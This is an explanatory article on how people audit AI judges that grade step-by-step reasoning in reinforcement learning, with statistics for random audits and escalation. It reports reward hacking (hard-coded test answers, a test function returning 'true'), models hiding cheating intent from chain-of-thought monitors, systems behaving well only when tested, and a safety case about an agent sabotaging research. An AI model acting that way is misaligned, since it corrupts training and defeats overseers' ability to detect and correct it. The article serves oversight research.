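# Human auditing and escalation for AI judges of reasoning

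## What does an AI judge of reasoning do, and what are people asked to check?

An AI judge of reasoning is a language model that grades another model's written reasoning in place of a person. Developers use such judges mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model, called the policy, attempts many problems, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever was rewarded most. When the reward comes from a judge, the policy gradually learns the judge's standard of good reasoning.

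Human auditing and escalation are ways to keep the judge's standard close to a human one. In an audit, people regrade some of the work the judge has graded. Escalation means sending a case to a person because of a warning sign such as low confidence or disagreement between two judges. Reviewers can read only a small fraction of what a training run produces, so the value of their work depends heavily on which part they read and what they do with their findings.

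### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward depends on the steps, where a step is one unit of written reasoning that a reader can accept or reject by itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the score of step t given the problem and the steps up to that point. Outcome rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the answer, but a single 0 after thirty steps doesn't show which step went wrong. Process rewards do show this, but they are harder to collect and, if the scoring rule is badly specified, easier for the policy to exploit.

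A worse problem with outcome rewards is that they reward bad reasoning when it reaches the right answer. For example, striking out both 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. But the method is invalid, since it also turns 26/63, which is about 0.41, into 2/3. An outcome reward gives the 16/64 solution full marks, which teaches the policy to cancel digits. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that even powerful models regularly reach correct answers through plausible but wrong steps. Step rewards let training correct for such cases, which *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) lists as one of their advantages.

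In a second example, from software, someone gives a model ten test cases and asks it for a program that calculates sales tax. The model copies the ten expected outputs into a table and has the program look them up. The program passes all ten tests but gets other sales wrong. No line of the code is false in the way that cancelling the sixes is false, but people would still reject it because it looks up the answers instead of calculating the tax. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes similar real cases, including one in which an OpenAI model had to write a complex test function and simply made it return "true", since the tests checked only for successful completion.

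The judge has to predict human endorsement, meaning whether informed people would accept the step as a proper way to reason. This differs from whether the final answer is right. Nobody should accept the cancelled sixes, even though they lead to a right answer, and a good step can appear in a solution that ends wrong because of a later slip. In school mathematics, informed people rarely disagree about a step. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether step grading will carry over to fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut. Reviewers in those fields would have to agree among themselves before anyone could call the judge wrong.

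### Why the grading passed from people to models

At first, people graded the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) released PRM800K, a collection of model-written solution steps that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The paper also compared graders trained on step labels with graders trained on final-answer checks by having each grader pick the best of 500 candidate solutions. The graders trained on step labels picked significantly better at every amount of data. A large reward model, rather than people, supplied the step labels for this comparison, so AI had already begun to take over the labeling in the same paper that released the human labels. Lightman and colleagues cautioned that their mathematics problems arguably exaggerate the main weakness of answer checking, which is that it accepts right answers with wrong reasoning.

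Zhang and colleagues say careful human step labels are prohibitively expensive, and describe the substitute that many groups adopted, Monte Carlo estimation. A model completes the solution several times from the step in question (eight times, in their experiments). They tried two labelling rules. Under one, the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer; under the other, its score is the share of completions that do. The method can therefore still accept a faulty step because it leads to the right answer. A completion that starts from the cancelled sixes already has the answer, 1/4, so the method labels the cancellation correct. An AI judge that reads the step itself at least addresses whether the reasoning is correct.

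To test how much the source of the labels matters, the same group trained some graders on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels, others on the same samples with labels from an AI judge, and others on about 264,000 samples with human labels from PRM800K. They then tested the graders on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them.

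| Source of the training labels | Finding the first wrong step (average F1) | Picking the best of eight solutions (average % of answers right) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| AI judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two columns rank the graders in opposite orders. The gaps in the right-hand column are small, but a team that looked only at final answers would have seen no reason to pay for human labels and would have chosen the grader that was worst at finding errors. People who check a judge of reasoning steps therefore have to read the steps as well as count right answers.

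Some developers now use a judge's grades directly in training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* with a judge of whole proofs. Papers on proofs usually call such a judge a verifier.

### Two ways to be wrong

Set against what informed people would decide, a judge's grade on a step can fall into one of four boxes.

| | People would accept the step | People would reject the step |
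|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | Agreement: a sound step earns reward | False pass: a faulty step earns reward |
| **Judge rejects** | False fail: a sound step loses reward | Agreement: a faulty step loses reward |

The two errors might be equally bad in a one-off exam, but in training the false pass is usually worse, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. Suppose one attempt in a hundred uses an invalid trick that the judge always passes, while honest attempts succeed half the time. If each round of training reweights the attempts by the reward they earned, the odds of the trick double every round, and after seven rounds more than half of all attempts use it. Real training algorithms shift the mix less abruptly, but in the same direction. A false-pass rate that looks tolerable at the start of training can therefore come from a rare trick that later becomes the usual method.

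A false fail, by contrast, tends to become less frequent during training, because the policy uses the wrongly rejected method less. The policy loses the benefit of that method, which can still be large. If the judge rejects the only sound method the policy has, training pushes the policy towards anything the judge will pass.

The kind of false pass matters as well as the number. A judge that passes fewer bad steps, but all of the same kind, might do more damage than one that passes one in fifty at random, because the policy can learn to produce that kind. Marking steps only "right" or "wrong" doesn't capture this, so reviewers also need to record what the fault was.

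The nearest evidence from real training comes from coding, where test suites rather than AI judges did the grading. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's research of March 2025, two ways of cheating the tests affected nearly all training environments, and people had to close the gaps by hand. This finding doesn't include how often the policy cheated within each environment, so it doesn't measure the growth in the toy example. But the same conditions apply to judges of steps, where the checker has a blind spot and the policy earns more by finding it.

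Judges do seem to have such blind spots, and to err on the side of leniency. The grader that Zhang and colleagues trained on an AI judge's labels passed 95% to 99% of the flawless solutions in four sets of problems, but found the first error in only 22% to 44% of the flawed ones. A miss can mean that the grader flagged the wrong step, so these figures overstate how often it passed flawed solutions. They are also results for the trained grader, not the judge itself, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Shao and colleagues observed similar leniency in models trained on final answers: the models often passed proofs with obvious logical flaws.

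Small error rates add up over a long solution. If a judge misgrades 1% of steps, independently of one another, the chance that it grades all 30 steps of a solution correctly is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so about 26% of 30-step solutions contain at least one misgraded step. To reduce that share to 5%, the judge could misgrade only about 0.17% of steps, or roughly one in 585. Independence is a simplification, because a judge that misreads one line of a hard argument may well misread the next, and clustered errors affect fewer solutions. At the same 1% rate, the share of affected solutions could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same few solutions, to 30%, if no two fall in the same one. In a proof, a single false pass is enough to let a broken argument through, so a reported accuracy of 99% means little without knowing whether it counts steps or solutions.

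### Which reasoning the judge reads

A judge could read a proof or worked solution that the policy writes for a reader, or it could read the private chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces while working toward its answer, which users often never see. All the step-grading experiments described above concern worked solutions. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, split theirs into steps at the blank lines.

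Rewarding or punishing a model's private chain of thought carries a known risk. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" about cheating, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. A readable chain of thought is worth protecting because a monitor can more reliably catch a model that writes out its intention to cheat than one that leaves it out, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains.

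OpenAI has since turned the advice into a guideline for graders. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, includes a guideline that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning. The guideline describes good practice and does not establish that every OpenAI training run already follows it.

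On this view, a judge whose grades serve as rewards should grade only the written solution. People can still read the chain of thought, and an AI monitor can flag passages in it, as long as the flags don't affect the reward. The drawback is that the judge can miss faulty reasoning. A policy might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes in its chain of thought, then write that it divided the top and bottom by 16. The judge and a human auditor would both be right to pass the written solution, but they wouldn't know how the policy reached the answer.

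### The basic scheme

The AI judge first grades every case against a rubric, the written standard for accepting a reasoning step. In a random audit, people then regrade cases drawn at random, each with a known probability of selection. The system also escalates doubtful cases to a person, whether or not they were drawn for the audit. Coverage is the share of cases that the judge decides without a person. The team periodically tests for drift, a change over time in how closely the judge's grades match the human standard, for example by having the judge regrade an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with frozen human labels.

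The team then has to act on the findings. If a single grade is wrong, they correct the label. If the judge keeps missing the same kind of error, they have to retrain it or rewrite its instructions. Sometimes reviewers disagree about a step because the rubric doesn't cover it. The team then has to fix the rubric, because a judge can't match a standard that people haven't agreed on.

Human reviewers in this scheme have two separate jobs, which are to measure the judge's error rate and to correct individual grades. Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 steps and reviewers have time to check 200. If they choose the 200 at random and find 6 wrong grades, they can estimate an error rate of 3%, or about 300 wrong grades in the whole batch, but they will have corrected only 6 of them. If they check the 200 most doubtful cases instead, they might find and correct 60 wrong grades, but they can't use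 that result to estimate the error rate among the 9,800 steps they didn't check.

Correction and measurement also have different deadlines. A correction helps the current round of training only if it arrives before the policy has learned from the wrong grade, which may leave very little time in a fast run. A measurement can come a day later and still help the team decide whether to trust the judge with the next batch.

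## Why must some of the checks be random?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for random checks in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. He was writing about machines that act, such as a system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery, rather than judges of reasoning. Such a system slows to human speed if a person must approve every action, but without any supervision, a simple rule can fail in a situation its designers never foresaw.

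Christiano proposed an arrangement in between, which he called a "human in the counterfactual loop". Whenever the system needs human feedback, it consults a person at random with a very small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it consults anyone, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Because the system doesn't wait for the answer, a reviewer can spend hours on a case that the machine decided in seconds. At 0.001%, ten million decisions would produce about 100 reviews.

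An AI judge of reasoning similarly predicts whether a person would endorse each step, and a random audit supplies the person's real answer for a few steps. Christiano gave two reasons for not lowering the chance of consulting a person to zero. People who never review anything forget how to do it, though he thought a few careful reviews a day would prevent that. The system also needs real human answers to learn from, and a weak system needs more of them than a strong one. He acknowledged that this setup adds a new way to fail, because the system can predict the person's answer wrongly.

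### Training on the cases the judge actually meets

Christiano's companion essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why the checks should come from live use. Developers normally label a set of examples, train a system on them and deploy it. This can fail if the live cases change over time, or if the system learned a pattern that held in the training examples only by accident. For example, a judge trained on solutions by an older model, whose errors usually came with clumsy wording, might learn to reject clumsy wording. It would do well on similar solutions but pass a newer model's fluently worded errors.

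Christiano's remedy is to let the system decide each live case, have people label a small random sample, and keep training the system on those labels. Because the sample is random, a fluent error is as likely to enter the training data as a clumsy one. The system should also do as well on the unlabelled cases as on the labelled ones, apart from sampling error. Each label has to be compared with the grade the judge gave before training on it, because a model can memorise its training examples.

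Auditing only works if the system can't predict which cases people will check. Suppose a team always audits the first problem in each batch, and the human grades replace the judge's as rewards. The policy could then earn the most by reasoning properly on the first problem and using tricks on the others. Choosing the audited problems at random after the judge has graded the batch prevents this. Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this.

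The human labels also have to be independent of the system's output. Wei Dai stresses this in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), which restates Christiano's scheme for systems that make predictions. In an audit, reviewers should therefore grade a step before they see the judge's grade.

The checks must also continue for as long as the judge is in use. A sample from last week covers only steps that last week's policy wrote, and training has since changed the policy. Even continuous checking leaves a lag, and Dai warns that a system might perform very badly while still adjusting to a change.

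Because of this lag, and because almost every decision goes ahead unchecked, the scheme is good enough only where no single error, or small number of errors, could be disastrous. Christiano (2021) calls such a setting "low-stakes" and defines it formally in *Low-stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the most damage any one decision can do, and k the number of decisions made before the system has trained on the latest data. The system can then do roughly ρk damage before retraining. The goal is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that does what people want, to grow no faster than ρk√T. The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making a hundred times as many decisions reduces it by a factor of ten. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for a simple class of learning problems, but Christiano argues only informally that neural networks should behave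 similarly.

Rewards in training usually meet the low-stakes condition, because one wrong reward among many thousands barely changes the policy. The condition might not hold when people act directly on a judge's verdict. For example, if engineers install a control system because an AI judge accepted its safety proof, one false pass could cause an accident.

### Why escalated cases can't measure the judge

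A team that already sends doubtful cases to people still needs random checks, even though most of the randomly chosen steps will turn out to be fine. Escalation selects cases because they look likely to be wrong, so the error rate among them can't be used to estimate the error rate among the others. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as verification bias. If auditors look mainly at answers that a model gave with low confidence, they see too few of its confident errors.

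Suppose a judge grades 100,000 steps and escalates 5,000 of them. Reviewers read all 5,000 and find that 30% of the grades are wrong. They also check 950 of the other 95,000 steps, chosen at random, and find 19 wrong grades.

| | Escalated steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Reviewed by people | 5,000 | 950 |
| Wrong grades found | 1,500 | 19 |
| Chance that a step gets reviewed | 1 | 0.01 |
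| Estimated wrong grades in the whole group | 1,500 | 1,900 |

The reviewers have read 5,950 steps and found 1,519 wrong grades. That pooled error rate of about 25.5% makes the judge look far worse than it is, because most of those steps were escalated as doubtful. The random audit found 19 wrong grades in 950 steps, or 2%, which implies about 1,900 among the 95,000 steps that were not escalated. Adding the 1,500 from the escalated steps gives about 3,400 wrong grades in 100,000, or 3.4%.

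The other steps still need checking despite their low rate of wrong grades. There are 19 times as many of them as escalated steps, so they contain more wrong grades in total. After reviewers correct every wrong grade they found, about 1,880 remain, nearly all on steps that nobody has read. That estimate is based on only 19 wrong grades found, so it could easily be off by several hundred.

Without the random audit, the team would know almost nothing about the judge's overall accuracy. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what can be established from a set of reviewed cases without assumptions about the rest. Here, the unread grades could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 96.5%. The upper figure is implausible, but the escalated cases alone don't rule it out.

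Escalation figures can also improve when the judge makes as many errors as before. Suppose that a month later the judge makes the same 3,400 errors, but is now highly confident in half of the 1,500 that it used to escalate, and so no longer escalates them. Then 750 more errors would go straight into the rewards. Reviewers would find only 750 wrong grades among the escalated steps, down from 1,500, and the team might conclude that the judge had improved. A random audit would show the error rate among unescalated steps rising from 2% to nearly 3%.

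The same bias affects retraining. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that people usually review a small, selectively chosen sample of a model's outputs, which breaks the standard assumptions of supervised learning. A judge retrained only on escalated steps would be trained on many cases where its confidence was already low and almost none of its confident errors.

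### Weighting each case by its chance of review

The table's calculation uses inverse-probability weighting, a standard method in survey statistics. Each unescalated step had a 1-in-100 chance of review, so each one reviewed counts as 100 steps. Every escalated step was reviewed, so each counts only once.

In symbols, let N be the number of steps the judge graded. For step i, let eᵢ be 1 if the judge's grade is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let pᵢ be the chance that a person reviews the step. The estimate is

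error rate ≈ (1/N) × the sum of eᵢ/pᵢ over all the reviewed steps.

For the example, this is (1,500 × 1 + 19 × 100) / 100,000 = 0.034.

The rule works because each step contributes its true value on average over many random draws. A wrong grade with pᵢ = 0.01 is reviewed in about one draw out of 100 and counts as 100 when it is, so it adds 1 to the sum on average. In general, a step adds eᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise, which averages to pᵢ × eᵢ/pᵢ = eᵢ. The sum therefore equals the true number of wrong grades on average, whatever each step's chance of review.

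The derivation divides by pᵢ, each step's chance of review, so the team has to know pᵢ, and it can't be zero. If reviewers skip solutions of more than fifty steps because those take too long to read, no weighting can recover the judge's error rate on long solutions. If reviewers are too busy to read every escalated step and pick the ones that look interesting, the chance of review is no longer 1, and nobody knows what it is. They should pick at random from the escalated steps.

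*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) refines this method by adding a model's predictions. The model first guesses the human verdict on every case, and the random audit then corrects the guesses. Suppose the model guesses that 1% of the 95,000 unescalated grades, or 950, are wrong. The audit of 950 steps should then find 9.5 wrong grades, but it finds 19. Each audited step stands for 100, so the extra 9.5 add 950 to the model's 950, giving 1,900 again. Good guesses that vary from step to step reduce the noise in the estimate. Bad guesses can increase the noise, but they don't bias the estimate.

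Ameur and colleagues compared this method with a common shortcut, in which evaluators measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its verdicts on every model. They used a partly simulated benchmark with four AI agents and graded whole episodes of work rather than reasoning steps. The shortcut misjudged an agent's success rate by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. The simulation supplied the judge's exact error rates on the original cases, but the shortcut still failed because the judge made different errors on different agents' work. In training, each update turns the policy into a slightly different model, so an error rate measured before the run may be wrong by the end.

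Adding AI judges cannot generally replace the audit. Suppose a judge passes a certain kind of faulty step 70% of the time. A majority vote of three independent calls to that judge would pass the step about 78% of the time, because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend random human audits as the default when the budget allows, with a panel of AI judges as a secondary check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports a test in which every judge on a panel failed on the same roughly 8% of cases. The estimates stayed valid because they depended on the random audits, and the judges affected only how many human labels the method needed.

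A judge's confidence can help in planning the audit even when it is unreliable. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers to multiple-choice questions by its stated confidence, sampled at random within each group, and weighted the results by group size. Several of the models they studied were strongly overconfident, but the method doesn't require accurate confidence. For GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.5%, checking 200 answers estimated accuracy with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. The same weighting works for steps, though errors may cluster within a solution and make the estimate less precise than one from 200 separate answers.

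### What an error rate contributes to a safety argument

Measuring an error rate is only useful if it supports some decision. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a safety case could use one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in the paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner.

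The argument requires training to bring the debaters close to their best possible play. At that level of play, the agent must be wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Its error rate must then stay below a slightly higher limit, ε, during use. Finally, an agent with error rate ε must be unable to cause an unacceptable outcome in the setting where it is used.

To support the claim about drift, Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training during deployment, as Christiano does. Their scheme puts every answer and action through a debate instead of drawing a random sample. A model that simulates human judgment decides the outcome, and the agent retrains at regular intervals. The whole argument therefore depends on how well the simulated judge matches real people. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out over training, but are concerned about systematic ones. A random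 human audit could measure how often the simulated judge departs from human judgment, and reviewers who record the type of each error could look for a pattern.

In the last part of the argument, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error is a bad action, and ask how many bad actions, Z, successful sabotage would take. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε, the limit on its error rate, is 0.1%, so it makes about ten errors per run. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent will normally fall well short, but if it takes five, the limit gives little protection.

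Even the reassuring case depends on how the errors are spread. Over 1,000 such runs, a 0.1% error rate allows 10,000 errors, enough for every action in one run to be bad. A limit on the average error rate doesn't rule this out, so the developers would also need evidence that errors don't concentrate in a single run. Buhl and colleagues address a related danger, that errors add up across runs, by resetting the agent's datacentre after each one. They say that current techniques can't support a strong version of the argument, and that it fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm.

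### Failures too rare for a random sample

Random checks are poor at finding rare failures. If the judge passes a serious fault that occurs once in 100,000 steps, an audit of 950 steps has less than a 1% chance of including it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that even billions of samples might not include a sufficiently rare failure. A low average error rate is not enough when the failure would be what Christiano calls a catastrophe in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), an event so bad that it must not happen even once.

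The objection holds for catastrophes but has less force for a judge used in training, where a fault that earns reward tends to spread. Suppose a trick starts in one step per 100,000, its share doubles every round, and reviewers audit 950 random steps per round. By the time the trick has grown to 0.064% of steps, there is about a 70% chance that reviewers have audited at least one step containing it. By 0.26%, the chance is about 99%. Reviewers would therefore probably find the trick while it was still rare, provided they recognised it as a fault. They would probably miss a trick that stayed at one in 100,000, but such a trick would have little effect on what the policy learns.

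Where one failure could be disastrous, people have to search for failures deliberately. In Christiano's 2016 proposal, an adversary invents situations meant to make a system fail. Each failure is added to the system's training data with a penalty, and the search repeats until the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried a version of this on a classifier meant to filter out text in which someone gets injured, using a tool that helped people find examples the classifier missed. For a judge of reasoning, reviewers could disguise the digit-cancelling trick in many different problems and see which versions the judge accepts. Those cases are useful for retraining but not for estimating the judge's error rate, because they aren't a random sample of its live work.

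Targeted search can also miss failures. The Alignment Research Center notes that users may try inputs the searchers never considered, and that a capable system might behave well whenever an input looks like a test. Its researchers hope to estimate the chance of rare failures from a network's internal structure, without finding an example. In the experiments they describe, this approach had not yet beaten methods based on importance sampling, which draws suspicious inputs more often than they naturally occur and then gives them less weight.

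An audit team can use importance sampling too. If 1,000 of the unescalated steps resemble a known trick, reviewers could read a random half of them instead of 1%. They would be fifty times as likely to read any particular one, and each step they read would count as 2 in the estimate instead of 100. This doesn't help with a trick nobody has thought of, so the remaining steps still need some chance of review.

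## How many cases must people check to know the judge's error rate?

In an earlier example, reviewers checked 200 random steps, found six wrong grades and estimated an error rate of 3%. Another random 200 might have contained three wrong grades, or ten. The standard error measures how much an estimate varies from one random sample to the next. For an error rate p and n independent checks, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

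The standard error here is about 1.2 percentage points. An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true rate in roughly 95% of audits. Here that interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%. This method is crude when reviewers find only a few errors. Wilson's formula is more accurate for small counts and gives 1.4% to 6.4%. With either interval, the team can't tell whether the judge errs on one step in 50 or one in 20.

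### The number checked matters more than the percentage

The formula includes the number of steps checked but not the batch size. Batch size matters only when people check a large part of the batch, because then few steps remain unchecked. The standard error is multiplied by about √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of steps checked and N is the batch size. For 200 steps out of 10,000, that factor is 0.99. The table assumes a true error rate of 3%.

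| Steps in the batch | Standard error if people check 200 | Standard error if people check 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 3.8 points (20 steps) |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points (200 steps) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 points | 0.12 points (20,000 steps) |

A team that always reviews 2% of cases will learn almost nothing about a small batch, and may do far more work than necessary on a large one. It makes more sense to decide how precise the estimated error rate has to be and calculate the number of checks from that.

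Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many checks, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n. Measuring a 3% error rate to within one percentage point either way takes about 1,120 checks, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 4,470. When errors are rare, the standard error as a fraction of the error rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of wrong grades found. In the earlier escalation example, reviewers found 19 wrong grades among 950 unescalated steps, which gives a relative standard error of about 23%. Reducing that to 10% would require finding about 100 wrong grades, or checking about 5,000 steps at a 2% error rate.

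An overall error rate also mixes false passes with false fails. If the judge rejects a tenth of all steps, an audit of 300 random steps will include only about 30 rejections, too few to show how often the judge rejects sound work. A team that needs both rates should draw one random sample from the accepted steps and another from the rejected ones.

### When reviewers find no errors

If reviewers find no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the judge's error rate is known exactly. Statisticians instead use the rule of three: if n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 checks, that limit is about 1%.

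If the judge misgraded 1% of steps, the chance that 300 random checks would find no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher error rate, a clean audit would be less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A single wrong grade among the 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

Long solutions require a judge with an error rate well below 1%. As calculated earlier, if the judge's errors are independent, it can misgrade at most one step in 585 for 95% of 30-step solutions to contain no misgraded steps. To support a claim that the judge is this accurate, reviewers would need to check about 1,755 of its step grades and find none wrong.

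Reviewers also have to fix the number of checks in advance. If they keep checking until they find 300 correctly graded steps in a row, they will eventually find such a run with almost any judge. A judge that misgrades 1.5% of steps will produce one after about 6,100 checks on average.

### Steps from the same solution

All of this assumes that the checks are independent, but a judge's errors may cluster within a solution. The within-solution correlation, r, measures how strongly they cluster. It is 0 if a wrong grade on one step makes wrong grades on the solution's other steps no more or less likely, and 1 if the judge grades either every step of a solution correctly or every step incorrectly.

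Take the average of m steps from one solution, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by m² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Statisticians call the bracket the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With 30 steps per solution and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. Ten solutions of 30 steps then carry as much information as 300/6.8, or about 44, independent steps. At a 3% error rate, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.0. If the judge graded all 300 steps correctly, the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 7% on its error rate, instead of 1%.

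Reviewers could avoid the clustering by checking one random step from each of 300 solutions. But to judge step 20, they would normally have to read the 19 steps before it. They would read an average of 15.5 steps per solution, or about 4,650 in total. At a correlation of 0.2, they would learn as much by checking 68 whole solutions, which contain only 2,040 steps. If reading a step takes as long as grading it, checking whole solutions is faster when the correlation is below 0.5. If the team checks whole solutions, it must calculate its margin of error from the variation between solutions, rather than treat each step as independent evidence.

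The correlation of 0.2 is only an example, and each team has to estimate its own from its audits. Training adds another source of clustering, because the policy attempts the same problem many times. A team that audited sixty-eight solutions to five problems would learn little about how well the judge does on other problems, so it is safer to draw problems at random and take one solution from each.

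### Using the judge's grades to save reviews

The judge grades every case, including those nobody reviews, so its grades can make an estimate based on human grades more precise. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, worked out how many human reviews this saves when the goal is to estimate the average human rating of a set of outputs. For steps, that average would be the share people would accept, which measures the quality of the policy's work and not the judge's error rate. The same mathematics applies to estimating the error rate, but the savings can be very different, as the end of this section shows.

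In Kim's two-stage design, the judge grades all N cases and people grade a random sample of n. Like the method of Ameur and colleagues described earlier, the design estimates results from a predicted human grade for every case, then corrects the estimate using the sampled human grades. Kim's predictions are based on the judge's grades.

The variance of this estimate has two parts. Let σ² be the variance of the human grades, π = n/N the chance of review, and ρ the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. If people graded everything, the variance of the average would be σ²/N. Because they grade only a sample, prediction errors add (1/N) × ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − ρ²). Here σ²(1 − ρ²) is the variation in human grades that the judge's grades can't predict, and (1 − π)/π accounts for scaling up a random sample to the whole set.

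Now let n* be the number of human grades that would give the same precision without any help from the judge. Their average has variance σ²/n*. Setting the two variances equal and cancelling σ² gives Kim's formula:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − ρ²)].

Putting n/N in place of π makes it easier to read:

1/n* = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N.

The human reviews have to account for the variation that the judge can't predict, and the judge's much larger set of grades accounts for the rest. In Kim's example, a team wants the precision that 200 human grades would give, ρ² is 0.7, and the judge has graded 2,000 cases. The team needs n = 0.3/(1/200 − 0.7/2,000) ≈ 64.5, so 65 human reviews are enough.

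More judging soon stops helping. However large N becomes, the number of human reviews can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this example. Having the judge grade millions of cases instead of 2,000 would save five reviews. A judge that predicts people better saves far more, as the formula shows for the same target of 200 and the same 2,000 judged cases:

| Squared correlation between judge and people (ρ²) | Human reviews needed | Floor with unlimited judging |
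|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. When most steps are sound, a judge can agree with people most of the time by passing nearly everything. Suppose people would reject 50 steps out of 1,000, and the judge also rejects 50, but only 25 of them are the same steps. The judge and the people agree on 95%, yet ρ² is only 0.22, and the team would need 159 reviews instead of 65.

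The team also needs a value for ρ² before it starts, usually from a small pilot, which Kim warns can overestimate it. If the team plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, its 65 reviews give the precision of 106 human grades instead of 200. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin of error would be 37% wider than planned. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values. Her formula also treats the human rating as correct and assumes one rater per case.

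### Checking some kinds of case more often

A judge may predict human grades well on algebra and badly on geometry, so checking both equally often seems wasteful. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 cases, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human grades needs at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second.

If every case has the same chance of review, her formula requires about 101 reviews, so the careful allocation saves only about seven. The gain is small because the best chance of review is proportional to the square root of the unpredictable variance. That variance is 3.5 times as large in the second group, so a case there should be less than twice as likely to be reviewed. Across the other combinations Kim tried, the saving ranged from barely 2%, when the judge was moderately good in both groups, to 12.9%, when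 it was good in one and nearly useless in the other.

A bad allocation adds many more reviews than a good one saves. Another of Kim's plans needs 195 reviews to reach the same target, 150 in the easy group and 45 in the hard one. A team that isn't sure where its judge is weak can check every group at the same rate without needing many more reviews than a good allocation would.

In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues report larger gains in estimating a different quantity, the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the judge's scores match human ones. They tried several methods of choosing cases, and the best result was a 41% improvement in the estimate's precision over random sampling. That figure doesn't carry over directly to an error rate.

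An adaptive audit uses the human labels collected so far to decide which cases people are more likely to check next. In the method from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, reviewers begin with a uniform random sample. Once there are at least 30 human labels, a statistical model uses them to predict the human label for each new case, with its uncertainty. The chance of review is then proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, given everything known before the review. If people would reject half the steps of some type, that standard deviation is 0.5, and if they would reject 2%, it is 0.14. A step of the first type would therefore be about three and a half times as likely to be checked. Every case has a minimum chance of review, so every type of step can still be checked.

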